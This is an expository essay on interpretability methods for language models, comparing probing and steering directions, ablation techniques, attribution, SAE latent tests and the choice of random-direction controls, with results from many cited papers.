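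Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, describes this case in his forum notes, *StefanHex's Shortform*, and credits it to a paper on how models represent truth. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, finds the direction that best separates true statements from false ones, which is tilted away from a₁ to avoid the unrelated variation. Subtracting the mean activation for false statements from the mean for true ones gives a₁ itself, if length and truth are uncorrelated.

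A commenter on the Apollo post reversed the roles of the two directions, proposing to read a feature with its own vector and steer it with the vector perpendicular to all the other features' vectors. Which account is right depends on how later layers read the features. If a later neuron estimates length using a₂ itself, adding a₁ shifts that estimate by 0.6 even though z₂ hasn't changed, while pushing along (0.8, −0.6) leaves the estimate unchanged. So even in a plane with two known features, the activations don't determine the best direction for an intervention.

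Experiments on real models also find a gap. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a continuous range of directions between a probe and a difference of means:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the mean activations of the two classes, Σ is the covariance within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ turns the direction away from dimensions in which examples of the same class vary widely, as the reading direction in the plane turns away from a₂. As λ grows, the direction approaches the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For a fair comparison, they measured each direction's steering effect at the same level of side effects, defined as the average KL divergence on unrelated sentences.

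At the main layer of every model, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best with directions closer to the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the model's answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, so the practical effect of using the wrong direction varies by concept.

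The difference of means is not always the best direction for steering. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which is about conflicting instructions, it separated the classes best but steered badly, raising the paper's measure of success from 0.132 to only 0.156. The average of four probes raised it to 0.530. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes vectors that detect a concept well but consistently push the model towards the opposite behaviour. Wattenberg and Viégas had given one reason to expect such differences between detection and steering. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), they suggested that a network might hold several "echo" vectors for one concept, with different effects on the output.

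In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B's chat version about real and invented places, people and events. From layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly distinguished real entities from invented ones. But adding the difference between the two groups' mean activations reduced refusals and made the model invent more. Multiplying a relevant SAE latent by up to 50 had no effect on refusals. A direction built from the output vectors of words such as "cannot" was better at producing refusals.

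Galeone and colleagues also report a cosine of 0.12 between a detection direction and this refusal direction, with similar values in other models. That number is less informative than it looks, because they built both directions by hand from short, overlapping lists of words. If all the word vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the shared words alone would give a cosine of 0.11. Low cosines also seem to be common. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compared probes for human values with directions that steer towards them in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and all twelve cosines were between 0.01 and 0.09. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be steered, since they found cosines near the chance level for both steerable and unsteerable behaviours. To find out whether a direction controls a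 behaviour, one has to intervene on it.

### Three claims about a direction

A successful intervention can support claims of very different strength:

1. Changing the activation along the direction changes what the model does.
2. The change is larger than for comparable directions.
3. The direction is a unit that the model's computation singles out.

Having some effect on the computation is very weak evidence that a direction is a feature, because random directions have effects too. If a later neuron in GPT-2 small reads the residual stream along a unit vector r, a push along a random direction typically shifts the reading 3.6% as much as an equal push along r. A large enough push along even a random direction can change the output noticeably.

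A direction's effect therefore has to be compared with the effects of other directions. Galeone and colleagues count a direction as causally relevant only if its effect significantly exceeds that of 100 random directions of the same length and of ten directions built from irrelevant pairs of words. On every query, one of their directions stopped the model from wrapping its JSON output in code formatting, and none of the 110 controls affected the formatting. In *Finding features in transformers* (2026), differences of means had an effect at much smaller perturbations than random directions did, but SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones. A larger effect than the controls have is weak evidence if the controls lie mostly in dimensions the model ignores.

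Even a fair comparison doesn't show that the direction is a unit of the computation. A direction 25° away from r has 91% of the effect of r, which in GPT-2 small would be about 25 times the effect of a typical random direction. The composed direction "red square" has a cosine of 0.71 with both "red" and "square", so its effect through either one would be about 20 times that of a typical random direction, even though the model in that example doesn't use the combination as such.

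Searching for the direction with the largest effect doesn't solve this, because that direction may not be one that any later neuron reads along. Suppose two later neurons read along unit vectors 60° apart. A push of length 1 along the first neuron's vector changes the two readings by 1 and 0.5, and the squares of these changes add up to 1.25. A push of the same length midway between the vectors changes both readings by 0.87, and the squares add up to 1.5, even though neither neuron reads along that direction.

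To support the strongest claim, an experiment has to distinguish the direction from its neighbours and from combinations of other features. With the coloured shapes, a researcher could change red to blue and check whether the output shifts by the same amount for squares and circles. Equal shifts would suggest that the model uses colour separately from shape. Unequal shifts would be some evidence that it treats particular combinations specially, but a later non-linear step can also produce them even when the layers read colour and shape separately.

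### Replies to the argument

One commenter on the Apollo post argued that interventions and controls can manage the first problem, structure that the model doesn't use. If changing a direction during a run has the expected effect on the output, the direction is probably not just a pattern in the data. The commenter also recommended training probes on shuffled labels and on networks with random weights, to see how much a method finds when there is no learned structure to find.

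This seems right about testing candidates, but the commenter also pointed out that a direction can be causally upstream of a learned feature without being one itself. Changing that direction would still affect the output, through the features downstream. Interventions can therefore rule out directions that have no effect, but they are less reliable for confirming that a direction with an effect is a learned feature.

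The commenter accepted that a method that found only the model's features would be more useful than sorting candidates afterwards, but hoped that reliable tests could guide the search for such a method.

Another commenter suggested that an SAE may find the right features but break them down differently from the model, and that researchers could then recover the model's breakdown from its later computation. The Apollo researchers replied that this defence would apply equally well to the raw coordinates of the residual stream, which represent the activations without error. They also thought the commenter had conceded their main point, because if researchers need information about the model's computation to identify which directions are its features, decomposing one layer's activations is not enough.

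The commenter answered that knowing which concepts a model represents, even without knowing exactly how, is very different from not knowing the concepts at all. In the commenter's view, it doesn't matter whether a model uses "red square" or "red" and "square", because models don't use human concepts anyway and researchers need a translation that people can understand. Researchers can also recover the influence of "red" by adding up the influence of "red square" and "red circle".

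I think both sides have a point here, though they are partly answering different questions.

A readable set of directions is useful for exploring a model and forming hypotheses about it. But readability is not evidence that the model uses those directions, since SAEs fitted to untrained networks also produce latents with clear explanations. A readable direction with no clean causal role could also mislead people who rely on it to monitor a model for dangerous behaviour.

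A third commenter suggested that steering along a direction, or removing it, is more or less enough to establish whether the model uses it. The reply was that researchers often don't know what the correct behaviour after an intervention would be, and that a direction with a high cosine similarity to a true feature would pass the same test. Interventions give some evidence about whether a direction is causal, but finding the model's own units is a more ambitious goal.

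That goal also assumes that there are such units to find. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that a feature's meaning lies in its use in the network. His example is a counter that tracks how many times a procedure has run. It could be essential to the computation and still match nothing in the input or output, so a list of top-activating texts would not reveal what it does. But he argues that a network can have knowledge without storing it explicitly. A chess program might reliably move knights correctly through a collection of circuits and heuristics, with no direction that represents the rule. Testing directions one at a time would then miss the rule, however carefully the researcher measured their effects.

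## Removing a direction and measuring what changes

Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by ablating it and comparing the output with the original. The result depends on what replaces the missing contribution, how far the removal moves the activation, and which part of the output the researchers measure.

### Removing a direction or a latent

To remove a direction d from an activation x, the researcher subtracts the part of x that lies along it:

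x′ = x − (x · d)d

The value along d is now zero, because x′ · d = x · d − (x · d)(d · d), and a unit vector's dot product with itself is 1. Values along perpendicular directions stay the same. If x is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), then x′ is (0, 4).

Later layers can write to d again. To prevent this, one can repeat the projection after every layer, or build it into the model by replacing each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream with (I − ddᵀ)W.

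Removing an SAE latent works differently. The activation is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction and an error, x = x̂ + e. The latent contributes fᵢ(x)dᵢ to the reconstruction, and subtracting that contribution gives

x′ = (x̂ − fᵢ(x)dᵢ) + e = x − fᵢ(x)dᵢ

Keeping e matters because it is often large. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, so passing on only the reconstruction would usually change the activation far more than removing one latent does. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) also keeps the error when searching for the latents behind a behaviour, and measures the error's effect alongside those of the latents. In its comments on that paper, Anthropic notes that the errors are hard to interpret. An account of the model that includes the error is complete even if the SAE has no latents,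 because everything is then in the error.

Projecting out a latent's direction and subtracting its contribution give different results when features overlap. With the earlier representation vectors a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and both features at strength 1, x is (1.6, 0.8). Subtracting the first feature's contribution leaves (0.6, 0.8), which is the second feature's contribution. Projecting out a₁ leaves (0, 0.8), so it also removes part of the second feature. Projection would also change activations in which the first feature is absent, whereas subtracting a latent whose value is zero does nothing. But subtraction is only as accurate as the SAE's estimate of the feature's strength.

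### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Projection is a form of zero ablation, since it sets the value along d to zero. Mean ablation sets it to m, the average value over some body of text:

x′ = x − (x · d − m)d

Resample ablation uses the value from an activation y that the model produced on a different text:

x′ = x − (x · d − y · d)d

These methods can give very different results when the average value is far from zero. For example, if the value is 9 on half of all tokens and 11 on the other half, the mean m is 10 and the variance s² is 1, and the three ablations move the activation by very different amounts.

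| Ablation | New value along d | Average squared change | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | m² + s² | 101 |
| Mean | m | s² | 1 |
| Resample | value from another text | 2s² | 2 |

Suppose a later neuron takes the value v and computes ReLU(v − 8), so its normal output is 1 or 3. Zero ablation turns the neuron off on every token. Mean ablation fixes its output at 2, and resampling leaves the output at 1 or 3 but gives half of the tokens the wrong one. If the value had been 10 on every token, zero ablation would still turn the neuron off, while mean and resample ablation would have no effect. The direction would supply a constant that keeps the neuron active but carry no information about the text. Zero ablation can therefore make a direction look like an important feature when the model depends only on its average value.

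Mean ablation requires choosing the text over which to take the mean, and that choice can decide the result. If a researcher tests a direction for French on French novels and takes the mean over those same novels, mean ablation will remove very little. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, mentions the need for this choice in a forum comment on SAE evaluation. He also says there that he doesn't think zero ablation is a great baseline and that his team used it mostly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work.

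For a sparse latent, zero and mean ablation are nearly the same. A latent that is 10 on 1% of tokens and zero on the rest has a mean of 0.1, so both methods remove almost all of its contribution where it is active. Zero is also an ordinary value for a sparse latent, whereas the model's activations may never have a value of zero along an arbitrary direction.

Even so, any of these ablations can produce an activation that no text would produce. If the direction for Paris is always active together with the direction for France, removing only one of them gives later layers a combination that never occurred in training. A large effect could then come from the unusual combination rather than from the loss of information about Paris.

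### Comparing changes of equal size

Suppose a latent with a decoder direction of length 1 has a value of 30 on a GPT-2 small activation of length 100. Removing the latent moves the activation by 30, while projecting out an isotropic random direction typically moves it by 3.6. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, because it is at its minimum of zero when nothing changes. Removing the latent would therefore have about 70 times the effect of removing the random direction, even if the model were equally sensitive to both. Dividing each effect by the distance moved would still leave the latent's effect about eight times as large.

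To compare them fairly, the researcher adds a random vector as long as the latent's contribution, on the same tokens:

x′ = x + αr, with α = fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

Here r is a random unit vector. If removing the latent still has the larger effect, the difference in size cannot be the reason.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic probably made the first direct comparison of this kind for SAE latents in a short note from April 2024, *How Strongly do Dictionary Learning Features Influence Model Behavior?* He trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each latent, he took a sample of texts on which it was active, multiplied its value by 0 (ablation) or 2, and ran the rest of the model. He measured the average increase in the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual next token, and compared this with the increase from other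 perturbations of the same size.

One of Lindsey's controls was a perturbation in an isotropic random direction. He considered this control arguably weak because real activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others, and an SAE's directions probably concentrate in the dimensions that matter. So he also tried stronger baselines. He concluded that the model responds to the latents' values significantly more than expected by chance, but called the results preliminary.

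The same experiment also shows that matching the size doesn't make two perturbations equivalent. Ablation and doubling move the activation the same distance in opposite directions, but *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Daniel, 2024) reports that Lindsey found ablation had a much greater effect. Daniel suspects this is related to his own finding that perturbations that partly subtracted the original activation changed the output more than others of the same length. If so, some of the effect of ablating a latent comes from removing part of the activation, whatever that part represents, and adding a random vector doesn't control for this.

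Lindsey's setup also makes effects easier to find, because only one layer comes after the ablation and later layers have little chance to compensate. His averages cover all latents, so they don't show whether most latents matter or only some. An increase in loss, like a KL divergence, doesn't show what kind of change the ablation caused.

### Selective neurons and readable labels

Researchers had compared activation statistics with the effects of ablation long before there were SAEs for language models. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues studied neurons in image classifiers. Many neurons respond mainly to one class of image, such as cats, and it was natural to assume that these were the important ones. Morcos and colleagues measured this with a selectivity index:

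selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A neuron that is active on only one class scores 1, and one that is equally active on every class scores 0. They then ablated neurons one at a time and recorded the drop in the network's accuracy. A neuron's selectivity was a poor predictor of the damage from removing it. They ablated neurons by setting them to zero because, in their networks, using the neuron's mean activation instead did more harm, so mean ablation isn't always less harmful than zero ablation.

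However, the result depends on which accuracy one measures. Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment the same year, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They also found that a neuron's selectivity poorly predicts how much removing it lowers overall accuracy. But removing one neuron could greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes, and selectivity predicted that well. A network with a thousand classes can lose most of its ability to recognise one of them while its overall accuracy falls by less than 0.1 percentage points. Similarly, removing a latent for a rare concept from a language model may barely change its average loss.

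In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) changed selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised selective neurons. In ResNet20, they could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing any accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Removing nearly all of it lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. In another network, lower selectivity improved accuracy. Increasing selectivity made every network they tested worse. So the networks did not need neurons that people find easy to label, though they might have represented the classes along directions that combine many neurons.

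*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a language model uses everything that a probe can read from its activations. Elazar and colleagues train a linear probe on BERT's activations for some property, such as a word's part of speech. They project out the probe's directions, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label. BERT then predicts words from the altered activations. This process can remove hundreds of BERT's 768 dimensions, which would damage its predictions whatever those dimensions represented, so they also remove an equal number of random directions for comparison.

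Removing part of speech hurt BERT's predictions far more than removing random directions did. Probes could tell quite accurately where phrases began and ended, but removing that information hardly affected the predictions. Across the properties tested, probe accuracy did not indicate how much BERT relied on the information. This is good evidence that a linear probe can find information that a model makes little use of, at least for predicting words. The cases where removal did hurt predictions are harder to interpret, because the projections also remove anything correlated with the property. Removing part of speech, for example, presumably also removes a good deal of information about the word itself.

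### Activation rank and ablation rank

Because ablating latents one at a time is slow, researchers often use a much faster approximation called attribution. Let y be the output of interest and g the gradient of y with respect to the activation x, a vector that gives the rate at which y changes as x moves in each dimension. Removing latent i changes x by −fᵢ(x)dᵢ, so for a small change, y falls by about

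attribution of latent i = fᵢ(x)(dᵢ · g)

This is the latent's value multiplied by the output's sensitivity to the latent's direction. Computing g takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the model, and each latent then needs only a dot product.

The approximation assumes that y keeps changing at the same rate until the latent reaches zero. Suppose a latent with a value of 6 is the only evidence for one of two tokens, and that token's probability is 1/(1 + e⁻⁶), or 99.75%. The curve is almost flat there, so the attribution is only about 0.015. But removing the latent reduces the probability to 50%, a drop of nearly 0.5.

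Using logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities, avoids this particular error. In the example, the difference between the two tokens' logits is 6, and attribution correctly predicts that removing the latent brings it to zero. Templeton and colleagues used such a difference in their analysis of Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and measured the logit for "Sacramento", the correct answer, minus the logit for "Albany".

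The five latents with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are plausible steps towards the answer. They would have been hard to find by looking for the most active latents, because the Lakers latent ranked 70th by activation across the prompt, California 97th and Los Angeles 162nd. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the largest attributions.

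A latent's attribution is the product of its activation and the output's sensitivity to its direction, so ranking latents by activation or by attribution would give the same order if the output were equally sensitive to every latent's direction. On this prompt the sensitivities evidently differed a great deal. In a second example, a man named John says he wants to be alone. The most active latents included one for the word "alone" and one for "be" in phrases such as "want to be", but the two that contributed most to the answer "sad" were for wanting to be alone and for sadness.

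Templeton and colleagues also checked whether the latents mattered for this question specifically or for any question about Kobe Bryant. When they asked about his team's biggest rival, the Kobe Bryant and Lakers latents still had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect, as expected for a question that doesn't involve the state. This is stronger evidence than a large effect on a single prompt, because it tests whether a latent's effect disappears when its concept is irrelevant.

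They call the Sacramento prompt "somewhat cherry-picked". With other comparison tokens, the method sometimes turned up latents broadly related to trivia questions or geography, and on some prompts it found no interesting intermediate steps. The figures of three and eight out of ten therefore show how much activation and effect can differ, but they don't estimate the typical difference. In the case studies, the correlation between attribution and ablation was 0.8, high enough to make attribution useful for choosing latents to ablate.

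Anthropic's later work relies heavily on a form of attribution. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace a model's MLP layers with a more interpretable approximation and trace how the parts of this approximation influence one another on a given prompt. The resulting graph describes the approximation, so researchers still have to test conclusions drawn from it by intervening on the original model.

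### Latents for single words

Templeton and colleagues ablated latents on a few prompts. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ablated latents on a much larger scale, using ones that are active on one word and its variants, such as "Manhattan" and "MANHATTAN". These latents are useful for this test because the expected effect is clear in advance. Removing the latent for a word should lower that word's logit.

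They surveyed 3.9 million latents in six models: GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. They sorted the SAEs into three families: GemmaScope, LlamaScope, and SAEs from the research community that use the BatchTopK design. GemmaScope and LlamaScope are public collections for Gemma and Llama models, though the paper counts GPT-2's SAEs with GemmaScope.

From this collection, they ablated only the latents whose decoder direction was close to one token's embedding and clearly less close to any other's. In Gemma-2-2B's GemmaScope SAEs, 2,626 of the 425,984 latents met this criterion. They subtracted each latent's contribution wherever it was active in 4,096 passages and recorded the average change in the token's logit. As controls, they ablated other latents from the same SAE whose average values were between half and twice the selected latent's, and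 measured the same token's logit.

Cho and colleagues then tested at each layer whether removing the single-word latents lowered the logit more than removing the controls did. It lowered the logit significantly more in 178 of 208 layers, after a correction for the number of tests. The table covers the seven combinations of model and SAE family in which they tested every available layer. To measure recovery, they applied the model's output matrix to the activation at the same layer and calculated the share of latents whose removal left the token's rank within twice its original value or within the top five.

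| Model and SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Median change in logit | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 98% |
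| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 96% |

Removing a typical single-word latent has a consistent effect, but in most of these models the effect is so small that it makes almost no practical difference. A change of −0.0024 in a logit lowers the odds of the token by about 0.24%. Only Llama-3.1-8B has a large median effect, which lowers the odds by 31%. The controls had smaller median effects, between 0 and −0.0012. Number words were the most affected, with 58% of their latents changing the logit by more than 0.1, compared with 38% for function words and 13% for nouns.

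The measure is also slightly odd. Because the model predicts the next token, a latent active on the word "Manhattan" is scored by how strongly the model predicts a second "Manhattan" right after the first. The test shows that the latent's effect is specific to its word, but not that the model needs the latent to predict text well.

Some of the effect may also be direct, without involving any later computation. The subtraction persists in the residual stream by default, and Gemma models use the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits. Removing a vector that points along a token's embedding therefore lowers that token's logit directly. Cho and colleagues tried to control for this by comparing each latent with the other latents closest to the token's embedding. At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, the single-word latents lowered the logit by 0.475 on average and the controls by 0.035. At layer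 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 1.91 and 1.32. However, few other latents were close enough to the embedding to make a good match. The typical gap in cosine was 0.18 for GemmaScope and 0.51 for LlamaScope, so the comparison doesn't establish how much of the effect is direct.

The effect generally grew with depth in the Gemma models. With Gemma-2-2B's GemmaScope SAEs, it averaged −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last quarter. Early ablations disrupted later layers 4 to 16 times as much as late ablations did, partly because more layers follow them. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the average effect was largest at layer 1, at −1.83, and had shrunk to −0.28 by layer 29.

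According to Cho and colleagues, the SAE family matters more than model size. They call the LlamaScope latents locally redundant because the token nearly always keeps its rank when one is removed, and suggest that other latents compensate. The table gives some reason for doubt. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest recovery but also by far the largest drop in the logit, which could happen if the token was so far ahead that it kept its rank anyway. The two models with LlamaScope SAEs differ in median effect by a factor of about 120. No model in the ablation results was tested with both LlamaScope and another SAE family, so the results can't separate the influence of the SAEs from that of the model.

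The comparisons within one model are more convincing. In the two smaller Gemma models, Cho and colleagues found 627 cases in which a GemmaScope and a BatchTopK latent at the same layer represented the same token. Removing the BatchTopK latent lowered the token's rank by 278 places on average, against 196 for GemmaScope. In one case, for "al" (as in "et al.") at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, the logit fell by 2.72 with one SAE and 0.38 with the other. Part of the difference may come from the size of the perturbations, because some of the SAEs have longer decoder vectors and matching latents by their values alone doesn't correct for that.

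The effect of removing a latent also depends on how many latents are active at once. At layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues compared TopK SAEs with the same dictionary size but different numbers of active latents. Removing a single-word latent lowered the logit by an average of 0.152 with 25 active latents, but by only 0.036 with 100. The language model was the same in both cases, so the fourfold difference comes from how the SAE divides up the activation.

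## Choosing a fair random direction to compare with

A random vector of the same length is the natural control for a perturbation, but the result can depend on how that vector is drawn. In GPT-2 small, SAE directions change the output more than random directions drawn evenly from the whole space. Directions from some SAEs also change it more than random directions that follow the spread of real activations, but directions from other SAEs change it less.

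### Why isotropic directions are easy to beat

Real activations vary far more in some dimensions than in others. Suppose ten of 768 dimensions have a variance of 100 and the other 758 have a variance of 1. An isotropic random direction is equally likely to point any way, so on average 10/768 of its squared length, or 1.3%, lies in those ten.

To draw a covariance-matched random direction, a researcher draws 768 independent Gaussian numbers, multiplies each by the standard deviation of its dimension, and rescales the result to length 1. (If the dimensions are correlated, the same recipe works along the principal components.) Here the first ten numbers grow tenfold and the rest stay as they are. Before rescaling, the expected squared length is

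10 × 100 + 758 × 1 = 1,758

and the ten high-variance dimensions supply 1,000 of it, or 57%.

If later layers responded only to those ten dimensions, the part of a push that affects them would typically be 6.6 times as large for a covariance-matched direction as for an equally long isotropic push. The KL divergence would be about 44 times as large, because it grows with the square of the push's size when the push is small. Principal component analysis and SAEs both favour directions that account for a lot of variance, so they would favour the same ten dimensions. Their directions would then have much larger effects than isotropic ones, even if the model made no special use of those particular directions.

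The imbalance is also large in real data. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) fitted a direction to annotated scores in each of five representations of text. These directions accounted for 1.63–4.82% of the total variance, while random directions accounted for 0.049–0.259% on average. Removing a fitted direction therefore removes at least six times as much variance as removing a typical random one.

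Covariance matching corrects for variance, which is only a proxy for what the model uses. In the earlier two-coordinate example, a covariance-matched control would be too weak, because most of its length would lie along the coordinate that the model doesn't use.

### Controls built from activations

A researcher can build control directions from activations instead of estimating a covariance. In the table, x is the activation under test and the y's are other activations. Each y can be either a real activation from an unrelated text or a sample from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real activations.

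| Control | Construction | Favours high-variance dimensions? | Subtracts the current activation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Any direction, with equal probability | No | No |
| Covariance-matched | Gaussian noise with the covariance of real activations | Yes | No |
| Difference | y − x | Yes | Yes |
| Mixture | y₁ − y₂ | Yes | No |
| Averaged random differences | Average of y₁ − y₂ over many random pairs | Yes | No |
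| Principal components | Directions of greatest variance | Yes, as strongly as possible | No |

A mixture of two generated activations, meaning one minus the other, is the same as a covariance-matched direction. The subtraction cancels their shared mean and doubles the covariance, but rescaling removes the effect of the doubling. A mixture of two real activations also keeps any structure that a Gaussian distribution misses, such as clusters.

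If activations are sums of features, mixtures are sums of features too:

y₁ − y₂ = the sum over i of (zᵢ(y₁) − zᵢ(y₂))aᵢ

About half of the features in this sum have negative coefficients, which may have little meaning in the model's computation. Still, a mixture is made of features, so it is not meaningless noise. A candidate direction that has only as much effect as a mixture could still be a feature, but its effect is not evidence that it is one.

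The difference y − x causes a problem that is easy to overlook. With x̄ as the mean activation,

y − x = (y − x̄) − (x − x̄)

If the deviations of x and y from the mean are equally long and perpendicular, each contributes half of the squared length of y − x. Moving x toward y therefore adds something from another text and removes what is particular to the current one. Halfway to y, half of the current text's deviation is gone. Because this move is partly an ablation, it isn't a fair control for a perturbation that only adds an SAE direction.

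*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) uses averaged random differences as its most demanding control. Its candidate features are differences of means over at least 30 matched pairs of prompts. Each control direction averages 30 differences between randomly paired activations from ordinary web text, so it has the same averaging but no shared concept. The control needs this averaging because averaging changes how many features a direction contains. If about 100 features are active in each activation, a single difference involves up to 200 of them, and an average over 30 random pairs involves up to 6,000, many of which partly cancel. *Finding features in transformers*, an earlier report on the same work, compared averaged candidates with single differences.

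Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also use principal components as a control, to test whether high variance alone is enough to produce an effect. But only a few components have high variance, and some of those may be features, so it is hard to interpret a result where feature directions and the top components have similar effects.

### An anomaly in SAE reconstructions

The choice of control first became a serious problem in work on SAE errors. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Wes Gurnee (2024) asked how well SAEs preserve what a model does. He replaced residual-stream activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, over 2 million tokens, and measured the KL divergence. For comparison, he replaced each activation with a random point at the same distance:

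x + ‖x̂ − x‖r

where r is an isotropic random direction. The reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much divergence, depending on the layer. SAEs seemed to make their errors in unusually harmful directions, which is why he called the errors pathological.

Gurnee ruled out some simple explanations for the gap. Shortening the original activation to match its SAE reconstruction, which tends to be too short, had almost no effect on the output. A buildup of errors across tokens couldn't account for the whole gap, which was still more than twofold when he changed only one token. The ratio was much lower, 0.9 to 1.7, for SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers. When he compared the reconstructions of individual tokens with 500 random vectors each, many did about as much damage as a random vector, and many others did far more.

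One of his hypotheses was that the random vector was a bad baseline. He imagined a 1,000-dimensional space in which activations occupied only 500 dimensions and the model mostly ignored the rest. Half of a random vector's squared length would lie in the ignored dimensions, which would roughly halve its KL divergence. That isn't quite enough to explain a ratio of 2.2, let alone 4.5, but a more uneven space could explain either.

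A commenter on the post suggested that the gap might be a good sign for SAEs. If later layers read the activation along certain directions and ignore small changes in each reading, the model would ignore most of an isotropic vector, which changes every reading slightly. An SAE that had learned the right directions but got some of the strengths wrong would have its errors concentrated in a few readings, where they would have a larger effect. Gurnee replied that the reconstructions should then nearly always be among the most harmful vectors, and that his data varied too much for that. The commenter's explanation and the bad-baseline hypothesis both predict that isotropic vectors will look harmless, so this experiment couldn't distinguish between them.

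### Better controls in GPT-2

Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim repeated the comparison with better controls in their workshop paper *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024). Their controls were isotropic directions, and differences and mixtures of both real and generated activations. They perturbed the residual stream just before layer 6 of GPT-2 small, at every position in 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or about 2 million tokens. They added vectors of increasing length, up to 101 (two real activations at that point are about 82 apart on average), and averaged the KL divergence over all tokens.

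Generated mixtures changed the output more than isotropic directions did. These mixtures amount to covariance-matched directions, so GPT-2 small is evidently more sensitive, on average, in the dimensions where its activations vary more. Differences changed the output more than mixtures did, with both real and generated activations. The comparisons gave the same results on 15 million tokens. Lee and Heimersheim concluded that subtracting the original activation makes a control unfairly strong, and recommended mixtures instead.

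Lee and Heimersheim then reran Gurnee's test. The SAE reconstructions again did much more damage than isotropic vectors at the same distance, but about as much as mixtures. At layer 6, this was true of SAEs with a range of L0 values. At other layers, the reconstruction was sometimes more harmful than a generated mixture and sometimes less. The anomaly thus largely disappears, but the variation between layers remains unexplained.

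There is another reason to doubt that the errors are pathological. Replacing x with x̂ also subtracts part of the original activation, namely whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the SAE explains 80% of the variance and its error is perpendicular to the reconstruction, the change has a cosine of 0.45 with the direction that removes the original's deviation from the mean, whereas a mixture typically has a cosine near zero. Mixtures are therefore a slightly lenient control for reconstruction errors, yet the errors did not consistently do more damage than mixtures.

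### SAE directions against the better control

To test individual latents, Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along the decoder directions of randomly chosen latents. They excluded latents that were never active. They also excluded latents active in the current sequence, so the push did not strengthen a feature that was already present.

Directions from every SAE tested had more effect than isotropic random directions. Whether they also had more effect than generated mixtures depended on how the SAE was trained and on its L0. SAEs with a lower L0 had directions with larger effects, but the forum version of the paper notes that this may be because those directions are closer to the top principal components, so it isn't clear evidence that sparser SAEs find more important features. A generated mixture follows the covariance only on average, so it doesn't correct for an SAE whose directions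 are concentrated even more heavily in high-variance dimensions.

Lee and Heimersheim compared directions from three SAEs with L0 values of about 30. They expected the end-to-end SAE, which is trained to preserve the model's output rather than just the activation, to have the strongest directions, but its directions had the smallest effects. Directions from a variant that is also trained to reproduce the activations in later layers had larger effects. At short distances they were still weaker than the ordinary SAE's directions, but the gap shrank at longer distances.

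They tentatively suggest that end-to-end directions behave more like isotropic ones because they are spread more evenly over the space. They also doubt that comparing SAEs at equal L0 is fair, since an end-to-end SAE preserves more of the model's performance at the same L0. The result therefore shows that training on outputs doesn't guarantee directions with large individual effects, but it doesn't show that end-to-end training finds worse features.

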